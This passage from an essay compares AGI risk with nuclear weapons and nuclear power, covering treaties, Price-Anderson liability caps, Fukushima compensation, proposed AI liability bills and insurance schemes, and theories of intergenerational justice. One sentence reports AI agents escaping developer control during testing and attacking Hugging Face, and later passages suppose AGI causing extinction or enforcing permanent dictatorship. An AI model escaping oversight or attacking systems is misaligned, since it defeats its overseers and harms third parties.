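Many countries fall in between. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection, so they are more like passengers in one of the planes. China would be a bystander in a war between India and Pakistan, but the general risk between China and India is reciprocal, because each could destroy the other's cities.

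Most other countries have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to make the risk reciprocal by acquiring nuclear weapons. Bolivia would have to break or leave the treaty to build a bomb. The nuclear powers that joined agreed to negotiate disarmament. In El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres describes disarmament as a legal obligation, not a favor. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving both countries without a binding limit for the first time since 1972.

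### What the outsiders achieved

In May 1984, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the nuclear powers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Their Delhi Declaration of 1985 cited new research on nuclear winter as evidence of the danger to countries far from any explosion. In 1986, they offered to help monitor a halt to testing. The Soviet Union had already suspended its tests, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. The Six Nation initiative drew attention to the danger but produced no treaty. India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, tested weapons in 1998 and is one of the two countries in the regional wars Xia modeled.

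In 1994, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Pacific island state of Nauru argued that a weapon used in one country could damage a neutral country and so violate its rights. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court agreed that the law of neutrality applies to nuclear war, but it did not conclude that the danger to neutrals makes every use illegal.

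The Court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war. But it could not decide whether a state might use them in self-defense when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president cast the deciding vote. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations.

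That duty has proved hard to enforce. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear states in 2014 for failing to disarm. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the Court dismissed them without deciding whether those countries had broken the law.

In 2017, countries without nuclear weapons wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in 2021 and has 75 members, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined.

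The treaty also requires members to help victims of nuclear tests and clean up contaminated land in areas they control, as the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains. Kazakhstan and Kiribati therefore have duties to people harmed by Soviet, British and American tests. Members that carried out tests also have a responsibility to help, but Russia, Britain and the United States are not members. Fletcher would make the countries that created the risk pay.

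Members met in New York on November 30, 2026, for the first conference to review the treaty. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, presided. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that rising tensions do not justify delaying disarmament, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Most of the reduction came from American and Russian decisions and agreements, and the UN expects the total to start growing again.

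### Whether deterrence protects neutral countries too

Defenders of deterrence can reply that neutral countries also benefit when great powers do not fight. A large conventional war could disrupt Bolivia's trade and food supply even if no nuclear weapons were used. Ossoff (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that some analysts see nuclear winter studies as further evidence that deterrence is important. Sagan thought that even a successful first strike could threaten the attacker's survival by changing the climate. A leader who believed this would have another reason not to attack, but that belief would not prevent an accidental launch.

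Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the great powers would fight once every 50 years, and each war would kill 20 million people in countries that took no part. That is an average of 400,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevented all of these wars, but a nuclear war would starve 3.2 billion outsiders, outsiders would be safer only if the chance of a nuclear war was below 1 in 8,000 a year. If much less soot rose into the atmosphere and 100 million outsiders died, the limit would be 1 in 250. Whether neutral countries benefit from deterrence therefore depends heavily on how much soot would rise, which is disputed.

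The long peace since 1945 cannot show that the risk of nuclear war is low enough. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would have about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. The peace is also weak evidence that deterrence caused it. If great-power wars happened at random with a 2 percent chance each year, the world would have about a 20 percent chance of avoiding them for 80 years. Deterrence might make neutral countries safer, but nobody knows the probabilities well enough to tell them that it does.

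Even if neutral countries gain, Hansson would ask whether they get a fair share. A nuclear state gets protection for its own territory, while Bolivia gets only whatever peace results. And if a few hundred warheads would deter an attack as well as several thousand, the extra ones endanger outsiders without improving deterrence. Cutting arsenals that far might still leave outsiders in danger, since 250 weapons starve 2 billion people in one of Xia's scenarios.

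### How far the comparison with AGI goes

As in the nuclear arms race, a few rivals developing AGI endanger one another and everyone else, but their intentions are different. A nuclear state wants its enemies to believe it would kill them, so it cannot make its weapons harmless without giving up deterrence. AI companies do not need their products to be dangerous, so a developer that learned how to control AGI could remove much of the risk and keep the benefits. This difference would shrink if governments began using advanced AI to threaten one another.

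AGI might also help the farmer in Bolivia directly, for example through new medicines, whereas nuclear weapons can at most help him by keeping the peace. This gives AI developers a better answer to Hansson, but it also means outsiders have more to lose from a ban. Bolivia gave up no weapons when it joined the treaty banning nuclear arms in 2019, but a ban on AGI might deprive it of new medicines.

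Governments own the nuclear weapons, so the Marshall Islands knew whom to sue. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a country that objects has to invoke the no-harm principle against the government that failed to regulate those companies. But a government can restrict a company by ordinary law, without first signing a treaty, though it may hesitate if it thinks a rival country would then pull ahead.

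For a treaty, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is when the danger begins. Nuclear tests have injured many people, and the physicists at Trinity had to consider whether the first one could destroy the world. But the famine that Xia and colleagues describe would begin only after someone used the weapons in a war, and states have kept thousands of warheads for decades without doing so. An AI model can escape its developer's control during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A rule against using dangerous AI would not prevent this, so outsiders would need rules on development and testing, like those in the nuclear ban treaty. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most of AI's dangers arise from deployment, rules on use would achieve more than rules on development.

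Outsiders have also begun gathering evidence about AI earlier than they did about nuclear winter. The UN's last broad study of the effects of nuclear war came out in 1988, two years after the number of warheads peaked. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

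## Nuclear power and liability shifted to the public

People who live near a nuclear power plant bear a one-sided risk. A bad accident could cost far more than the plant's owner is worth, but governments wanted the electricity, so they wrote special rules for who would pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it acknowledges that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

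### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear plant for at most about $60 million. A 1957 government study put the property damage from the worst possible accident at up to $7 billion, and power companies did not want to build plants with so little insurance. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's total liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government up to $500 million more.

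Congress later moved most of the government's share to the industry.

| Who pays | When they pay | Most they can owe |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurers | First | $500 million |
| Owners of all large reactors | When the plant's insurance runs out | About $15 billion |
| Congress | Above the cap, if it chooses to | No fixed amount |

Suppose an accident at a US nuclear plant causes $10 billion of damage outside the plant. The plant's insurers would pay $500 million. The owners of the country's 95 large reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, even if they had done nothing wrong. The most they can owe is about $158 million per reactor, according to CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress. Adding a surcharge of up to 5 percent and the $500 million of insurance brings the total to the "more than $16 billion" given in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's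 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owners do not have to save their share in advance. They pay it after an accident in yearly installments of less than $25 million per reactor, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive.

Victims cannot collect damages above the cap from anyone in the industry. The president must send Congress a compensation plan, and the Act commits Congress to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully. But Congress could decide to pay nothing more, and no court could order it to pay more.

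In return, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator declined to do so after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The insurers nevertheless began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days.

The Act was due to expire for new reactors at the end of 2025. Congress put a 40-year extension in a large spending package, as Picon (2024) reported in *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop*. The extension became law in March 2024 and runs until the end of 2065. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress renewed the Act "without a single hearing".

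### The neighbors who challenged the cap

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. An environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived nearby challenged the $560 million liability cap as unconstitutional. A federal judge agreed, finding that the cap bore no reasonable relation to the damage an accident could do, gave victims nothing adequate in exchange for their right to sue, and made injured people bear a cost that society as a whole should share. He also thought it encouraged carelessness.

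In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the district court's decision without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress could reasonably cap liability to encourage private companies to build reactors, since an accident costing more than $560 million seemed extremely unlikely. He thought the Price-Anderson Act gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, in which they might win a judgment against a bankrupt company. He also doubted that the cap would make Duke careless, because an accident could still destroy its plant and ruin the company.

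Burger also relied on Congress's commitment to act if the money ran out. On fairness, this is the weakest part of his reasoning, because the neighbors gave up a legal claim for a promise they could not enforce. The Court had to decide only whether Congress had acted rationally, not whether the exchange was the fairest one available. The case therefore shows that a cap can be lawful, but not that it treats the neighbors justly.

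To bring the case, the neighbors had to show that the Act was already harming them. The Court accepted that the plants would probably not be built without the cap, and that once built they would warm the local lakes and release small amounts of radiation. It therefore did not need to decide whether living with the risk of an accident is itself an injury. Hurd would deny that it is. But if the plants depended on the cap, Congress had both helped create the danger and limited what its victims could recover.

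### What the cap is worth

A liability cap is a subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against damage above it. Economists estimate the subsidy's value by multiplying the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap by the damage that would go unpaid. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For 95 reactors, these figures come to about $2.1 billion, $220 million and $57 million a year.

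Estimates of the subsidy differ mainly because very large accidents are too rare to count reliably. Suppose one would cost $200 billion, leaving $184 billion above the liability cap. The annual subsidy per reactor is $184,000 if the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, and $18.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years combined and have had two accidents on this scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which suggests the higher figure. Engineers can fairly object that no American regulator would have licensed the Chernobyl design.

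The answer also depends on what would happen without the cap. If a company worth $20 billion caused the same accident and had to pay everything it owned, the victims would get $20 billion. Under the Act, they get $16 billion, mostly from other companies. By this comparison, the cap saves the industry as a whole only $4 billion, or $400,000 per reactor each year if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000. The other $180 billion would go unpaid even without the cap, because the company would not have the money.

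### Fukushima, where there was no cap

Japan's 1961 law on nuclear damage made the operator of a plant strictly liable for an accident, with no upper limit, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover per site.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people left their homes. The law excused an operator from liability if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage, but the government did not accept that the tsunami qualified. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was therefore liable for all the damage.

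In 2023 the government put the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, 195 times the required cover. Of that, ¥8 trillion is for dismantling the reactors and ¥15.4 trillion is for compensating people, decontaminating land and storing contaminated soil. At ¥150 to the dollar, the ¥15.4 trillion is about $103 billion, more than six times what the American industry would have to pay for one accident.

TEPCO could not pay the compensation, so the state created a public body to fund it with money raised from government bonds. In 2012 the state also bought a controlling stake in TEPCO for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are repaying the compensation money over decades without interest, so taxpayers pay the interest on the bonds. The companies' customers fund part of the repayments through their bills. Since 2020, even people who buy electricity from suppliers with no nuclear plants have contributed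 through charges for using the power grid.

In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, a sum none of them could have paid. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

TEPCO's unlimited liability gave victims a legal claim to full compensation, which the government had to find a way to honor, though the cost still reached the public. Many evacuees received ¥100,000 a month for distress without proving that TEPCO had been careless. Americans in the same position could claim a share of $16 billion and then ask Congress for more. By keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy, the Japanese rescue also protected the banks that had lent it money, which had a much weaker claim to help.

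### Victims in other countries

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and contaminated much of Europe, the Soviet Union belonged to no treaty on nuclear liability and paid foreign victims nothing. The main treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the operator liable without proof of fault, protect its suppliers from claims, and generally send all lawsuits to courts in the country where the accident happened. Tran describes the Paris system as combining at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together. The total is €1.5 billion, about a tenth of the American total.

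A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, creates an international fund and generally reserves half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened. The United States and Japan are members. No comparable fund exists for AI accidents, so the farmer in Bolivia has less protection from a model in California than people in member countries have from a foreign reactor.

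### Who gains from a cap

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say Congress made a one-sided risk worse. People who live near a nuclear plant don't endanger anyone at the plant, but after a severe accident they would have to bear the loss or ask taxpayers to share it. Fletcher would accept a public subsidy for the plants but not uncompensated victims, so the Act would satisfy him only if Congress kept its promise to compensate them.

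Defenders of the Act reply that everyone uses electricity, including the plant's neighbors, and that victims get prompt and certain payment from a fund that no single company could provide. If a company worth $5 billion caused a $16 billion accident, its victims would get at most $5 billion plus the company's insurance under ordinary law, but full compensation under the Act.

This is a good argument for the shared fund, but not for the cap. Japan let victims collect compensation without proving fault and set no limit on liability. Germany abolished its cap in 1985 and kept running reactors until 2023. An insurer needs a limit on its own policy, but the company it insures can still be liable for damages above that limit.

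The cap reassures investors, who could lose everything in a single accident, however unlikely. But if the Congressional Budget Office is right that the cap is worth less than 1 percent of the cost of new nuclear power, customers could afford to pay for that protection themselves. If it is worth much more, people living near the plants are heavily subsidizing everyone else's electricity.

### The same bargain for AI

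In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes adapting this system to frontier AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. It would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability. Trout cites Fletcher's account of nonreciprocal harm in support of strict liability.

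Trout defends the cap by pointing out that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. A cap well above that wealth, together with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than unlimited liability without insurance. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That argument was stronger in 2024. A company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic might be after its stock market listing, could lose most of its value in a disaster and still pay more than $200 billion, so the cap would protect its shareholders at the victims' expense.

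He also expects insurers to make AI safer. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and American reactor owners must pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. When a power company once ignored warnings from the industry's safety institute, the institute went to the company's board, and the chief executive lost his job. AI companies might learn to police each other in the same way, though there are far fewer of them to share a loss. Five developers would each have to pay $40 billion to cover a $200 billion loss.

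In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a nonprofit insurer owned by the AI companies, with the government covering losses too large for it. Trout was by then working for a company that insures AI agents, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. The paper warns that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one defect could produce claims everywhere at once. The nuclear pool can work partly because an accident at one reactor does not usually damage reactors at other sites.

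Trout and colleagues also describe the government as paying the top layer under Price-Anderson. This overstates the precedent, because a binding guarantee for AI would go further than anything Congress has promised people who live near a nuclear plant. A guarantee could also make developers less careful, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance had this effect. They propose that the government require security measures, disclosure or payments in return.

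### Charging developers before they train a model

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure risks that no private insurer would cover and charge developers according to the danger. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million.

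The experts would include the developers, who know their own systems best but want low fees. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose "1 in 1,000" and the group expected 20 percent, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so an expert who expects the rest to be honest should do best by answering honestly.

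A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the reward. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but those answers would still affect its rivals' fees, giving it a reason to exaggerate the danger. He therefore wants most of the experts to have no stake in the result.

The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout criticizes the old nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, so a safer plant of the same size paid no less. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Unless the experts also rated each developer, a careful company and a reckless one would pay the same for models of the same size.

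Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The formula suits research that helps every developer but that none wants to pay for alone.

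Trout concedes that a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction either. His fee would then work as a tax on the risk, which is what Hurd thought Fletcher's theory implied. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 billion per training run, and many developers would probably decide not to train the model. But the money would fund research and other public programs, and the farmer in Bolivia would receive none of it directly.

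### Bills that would protect developers

Some American lawmakers have proposed limiting AI developers' liability without setting up an insurance fund. Their bills ask for safety measures or disclosure instead.

| Bill | Protection for developers | What they must do in return | Stage or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, and follow the protocol before release | Returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 |
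| California SB 813 | A defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage | Pass audits by a private body that the state has approved | As amended on May 1, 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act | No liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their AI | Publish details of the AI's training, limits and known failures, and avoid recklessness and fraud | As introduced in the US Senate in 2025 |

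The Illinois bill goes furthest in moving the risk of a catastrophe to the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and from a model that acts without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that negligently released a model that caused such harm would owe the victims nothing if it had met the bill's conditions. The bill would not protect the developer if the harm fell below these thresholds.

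The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable. The best argument for a liability shield is that a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer. Price-Anderson addressed that risk by requiring insurance and a shared fund, but SB 3444 requires neither. Developers need only include a "high-level summary" of most safety measures in the published protocol, and they may remove trade secrets from it.

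OpenAI supported SB 3444 as a step toward consistent safety rules across the states, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote before the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills. Legislators passed a different bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires large AI companies to write risk-reduction plans and have yearly independent audits, ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports.

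Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, warns that the private auditors in California's SB 813 would depend on developers for business and might compete for it by being lenient. The federal RISE Act would make the professional who uses an AI responsible for its mistakes. A doctor can at least decide whether to trust a diagnostic tool and can buy malpractice insurance, but she may struggle to judge the tool if the developer's documentation is poor or outdated.

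Haykel considers a narrower liability shield that would apply only to claims from a developer's customers. People who never agreed to use the product could still sue. This distinction fits the idea of reciprocity, because customers can negotiate terms or refuse the product, while bystanders can do neither. Haykel also points to the US oil spill fund, which can compensate victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay, and then try to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for AI would pay victims quickly, and the developer would still owe the money.

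Other members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has released a draft bill to do this, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks.

Which members of the public bear the cost depends on the approach Congress chooses. If Congress guaranteed payment above a cap, American taxpayers would bear it, and they can vote against the politicians who agreed to it. If Congress shielded developers without creating a fund, the victims would bear the cost, including people in Bolivia who can't vote in the United States.

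## Risk to people not yet born

People who will live in 2200 cannot vote today, and a developer that harms them will probably have closed long before they could sue. They also cannot endanger the developer's current employees. A child born next year might grow up to injure an elderly AI researcher in a car accident, but nobody born after the researcher's death could. Every risk we impose on people whose lives never overlap with ours is therefore nonreciprocal.

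A sound dam and a leaking pit of plutonium could each kill someone in 2200. The victims would pose no danger to us in either case, so Fletcher's comparison between the two parties gives the same result for both. If one-sidedness alone made a risk wrong, we could hardly build anything that outlasts us. Simons's other measure, a fixed background level of risk, can distinguish the dam from the pit, because a sound dam might stay below that level. But setting the level means deciding how much danger one generation may leave to the next, and that requires a theory of what generations owe each other.

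### Barry's attack on justice as reciprocity

In theories of justice, reciprocity usually means an exchange of benefits. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice are useful only among people who are roughly equal in power and have to share moderately scarce resources. Rawls adopted similar conditions and saw that later generations do not meet them. He wrote that we can help posterity, but "it can do nothing for us".

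On this view, future people have no claims of justice because they are powerless. Fletcher's theory suggests that they do have such claims, because their inability to endanger us makes the risk we impose on them one-sided.

The British political philosopher Brian Barry rejected the condition of equal power. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt, 2015) recounts his example of Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who demanded justice from the United States. A follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud that justice had no place between Indians and whites, because rifles were superior to bows. Barry thought this discredited the condition. The course notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* explain that he started instead from the fundamental equality of human beings, which does not depend on when they live.

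The main objection to Barry's approach is that it gives people little motive to comply. Brandstedt finds such principles "lofty" and wants a theory of justice closer to what people care about. Barry himself admitted that justice would probably demand more than people were likely to do. This is a serious practical problem, but it is a poor reason to deny that future people have claims. Red Cloud had a claim to justice even though many of his opponents had no wish to treat him justly.

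The living may also depend on the unborn more than Rawls supposed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects would lose their value if we knew that humanity would soon die out. A scientist might see little point in a cancer treatment that would take 80 years to develop. Investors would stop buying long-term bonds if nobody would be left to repay them. But future people cannot withdraw this support in protest, and the support does not endanger us, so the risks we impose on them remain one-sided.

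### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls still wanted to show that each generation must save something for the next. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belong to. At first this approach seemed to fail. The choosers can't change whether earlier generations saved, so self-interested choosers would save nothing.

In 1971 Rawls solved the problem by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants. Barry objected that this makes "the limits of caring" the limits of justice. Most people care about their grandchildren, but few feel anything for a stranger 10,000 years from now. Rawls later dropped the assumption and asked the choosers to pick a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

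Under the resulting principle, a generation must save until just institutions are secure. After that, it only has to maintain them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. Barry approved of the revised argument but thought it forced Rawls to abandon the idea that justice applies only among people who can cooperate.

For AGI, the more important weakness is that Rawls was writing about savings. A society could save the right amount and still take a 1 percent chance of destroying everything it had saved. Rawls also assumed a fixed number of future people for most of his argument, so he did not consider a choice that might reduce that number to zero. His principle is more useful against a danger to just institutions than against extinction.

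### Passing on what we received

In another theory, each generation is like a group of hikers in an unstaffed mountain hut, who cannot repay the people who left it clean but can leave it clean for the next party. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, calls this descending reciprocity and divides it into two claims. The first is that we owe the next generation something because we received something from the last one. The second is that we must pass on at least as much as we inherited, which includes technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment as well as money.

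The main objection is that a gift does not usually create a debt. Nozick made the same point with his example of neighbors who broadcast music and then demand a day's work in return. Gosseries replies that a generation that keeps everything for itself is a free rider, because it benefits from its predecessors' sacrifices without making any. But not everything we inherited was made as a sacrifice for us, since Victorian engineers, for example, built railways mainly so that Victorians could travel.

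Inventions are also a problem for the theory. The first generation of humans inherited nothing, so it would have owed nothing to the second. Gosseries observes that every generation is in the same position with the things it invents. An AI developer could argue that its generation did not inherit AGI and so owes nobody a share of it. That argument would not excuse a developer whose AGI destroyed what that generation did inherit.

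Gosseries doubts that reciprocity captures our sense of justice at all. Most people think society should care for someone with severe disabilities from birth, regardless of what that person can give back. Reciprocity could also let each bad generation lower the standard for the next. If we pass on half of what we received, our children could pass on that half and claim to have done their duty.

### Electricity now, radioactive waste later

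These theories apply to nuclear waste, for example. A reactor might supply electricity for 60 years, but its spent fuel remains hazardous for more than 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations. The United States has roughly 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent place to store it.

American customers who used nuclear electricity paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward disposing of the waste, until the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014. The resulting fund holds more than $40 billion. The fee divided the cost fairly among living people, but the money will not protect people in the future until the government builds a repository.

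The US Environmental Protection Agency's first radiation limit for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, covered 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected the cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had found that exposure might peak much later. The agency then extended its rule to a million years but allowed a higher dose after the first 10,000.

| Period after closure | Highest permitted dose to a nearby resident |
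|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 0.15 millisieverts a year |
| From then until 1 million years | 1 millisievert a year |

The later limit is nearly seven times as high as the earlier one, though still only about a third of the natural radiation an average American receives. Nobody can predict doses so far ahead with much precision, but that uncertainty is no reason to think the people who receive them matter less.

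Economists often give less weight to costs that arise later. At 3 percent interest, 38 cents invested today would grow to $1 million in 500 years, so a government might set aside 38 cents for $1 million of damage 500 years from now. This works only if someone looks after the account that long. If the same rate were applied to lives, one death today would be as bad as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls and Parfit both reject giving people's well-being less weight merely because they live later.

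Nuclear power is easier to justify under descending reciprocity. Reactors have replaced some coal plants, so later generations inherit less carbon dioxide along with the waste. This benefits people in 2100, but the benefit is much harder to identify for someone living beside the waste repository in 50,000 years, and Hansson would ask what that person gets in return.

### Harming someone who would not otherwise exist

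Suppose a government can bury its waste deep underground or store it cheaply near the surface, and it chooses the cheap site. Cheaper electricity changes where factories open and which partners people meet. Three hundred years later the site leaks, and a woman develops cancer. If the government had chosen the deep site, her ancestors would never have met and she would not exist. As long as her life is worth living, the government's choice has not made her worse off.

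The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It arises easily because even modest policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The European Commission has estimated that the Erasmus student exchange program may have led to more than a million births. Building AGI would change far more lives than a student exchange program.

The problem is awkward for Fletcher because damages normally put a victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and Marta would not have existed without the government's choice.

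Part of the answer is that choosing the site and letting it leak are different acts. If engineers could have repaired the site when Marta was a child, their failure to do so harmed her in the ordinary sense, because she already existed and the repair would have kept her healthy. This answer does not apply if the leak was unavoidable once the government had chosen the site.

Some philosophers therefore measure harm against a minimum standard. On their view, the government harms Marta if its choice leaves her below the level of well-being that everyone is owed, even though she could never have had a better life. This standard cannot be the whole definition of harm, because a thief who steals a millionaire's car harms him but leaves him far above the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a combined definition, under which an act can harm someone either by making them worse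 off or by leaving them below the minimum.

Parfit himself thought it makes no moral difference whether the same people would have existed. He imagined a program that treats a condition in fetuses and another that prevents it by asking women to delay conception for two months. The second program changes which children are born, but he thought canceling it would be just as bad as canceling the first.

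### If AGI kills everyone

If AGI causes human extinction, later generations will never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs the people who would have lived.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent a vast number of people from being born
- it would end civilization and rational life
- it would cause living people pain or early death
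- it would traumatize people who knew that it was coming.

As a contractualist, she looks for people who could object on their own behalf, and only the last two reasons involve such people. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, humanity would die out without anyone being wronged.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) replies to Finneron-Burns and to Frick, who reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. The difficulty is that every couple who uses contraception would then be denying such a claim. Other considerations could outweigh it, but most people do not think there is a claim to outweigh.

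An AGI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion living people on any of these views. The views differ on how much worse extinction would be than those deaths alone. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 trillion people would be born over the next million years. If possible people count as much as living people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 130 million future lives, in addition to 8,000 living people.

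Someone can deny that people not yet born have a claim to be brought into existence and still think that extinction would be worse than eight billion deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty not to destroy the valuable things that earlier generations passed on. We would owe this duty to the people who created them and to living people whose projects depend on them. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a means of extinction makes people less secure even if it never kills anyone.

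None of these arguments makes the risk of extinction more one-sided in Fletcher's sense, because people who never exist are not in danger. The clearest victims of that risk are living people, such as the farmer in Bolivia.

### If AGI makes a bad government permanent

AGI could also leave humanity alive under a government that nobody could remove. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. A ruler who could replace them all with machines would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and the machines could keep enforcing his rules after he died.

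The farmer's great-grandchildren would then exist and suffer. If harm includes leaving people below a minimum standard, the ruler would harm them even if they owe their existence to the history that brought him to power. Any plausible standard includes basic freedoms, which they would lack. The outcome would also violate Rawls's principle, which requires each generation to preserve just institutions.

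Steigleder required that people in the worst position, or at least their descendants, be able to escape that position. A permanent dictatorship would also make this impossible. Nuclear waste is less troubling in this respect, because people who discover a leaking container can move it or move away.

A theory based only on the rights of future people can therefore provide a stronger objection to permanent oppression than to extinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one. Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests rights are only part of what matters about the future.

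### The people with the most to gain

Defenders of AGI can also appeal to future generations. If AGI cured most diseases, people alive today might benefit for a few decades, but people born later would benefit all their lives, and there could be far more of them. By this argument, later generations would lose more than we would if humanity gave up AGI forever.

However, the same argument supports patience. Suppose humanity will last a million years if it avoids disaster. Delaying AGI by 50 years would deprive later generations of 1/20,000 of its benefits. If every future life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points.

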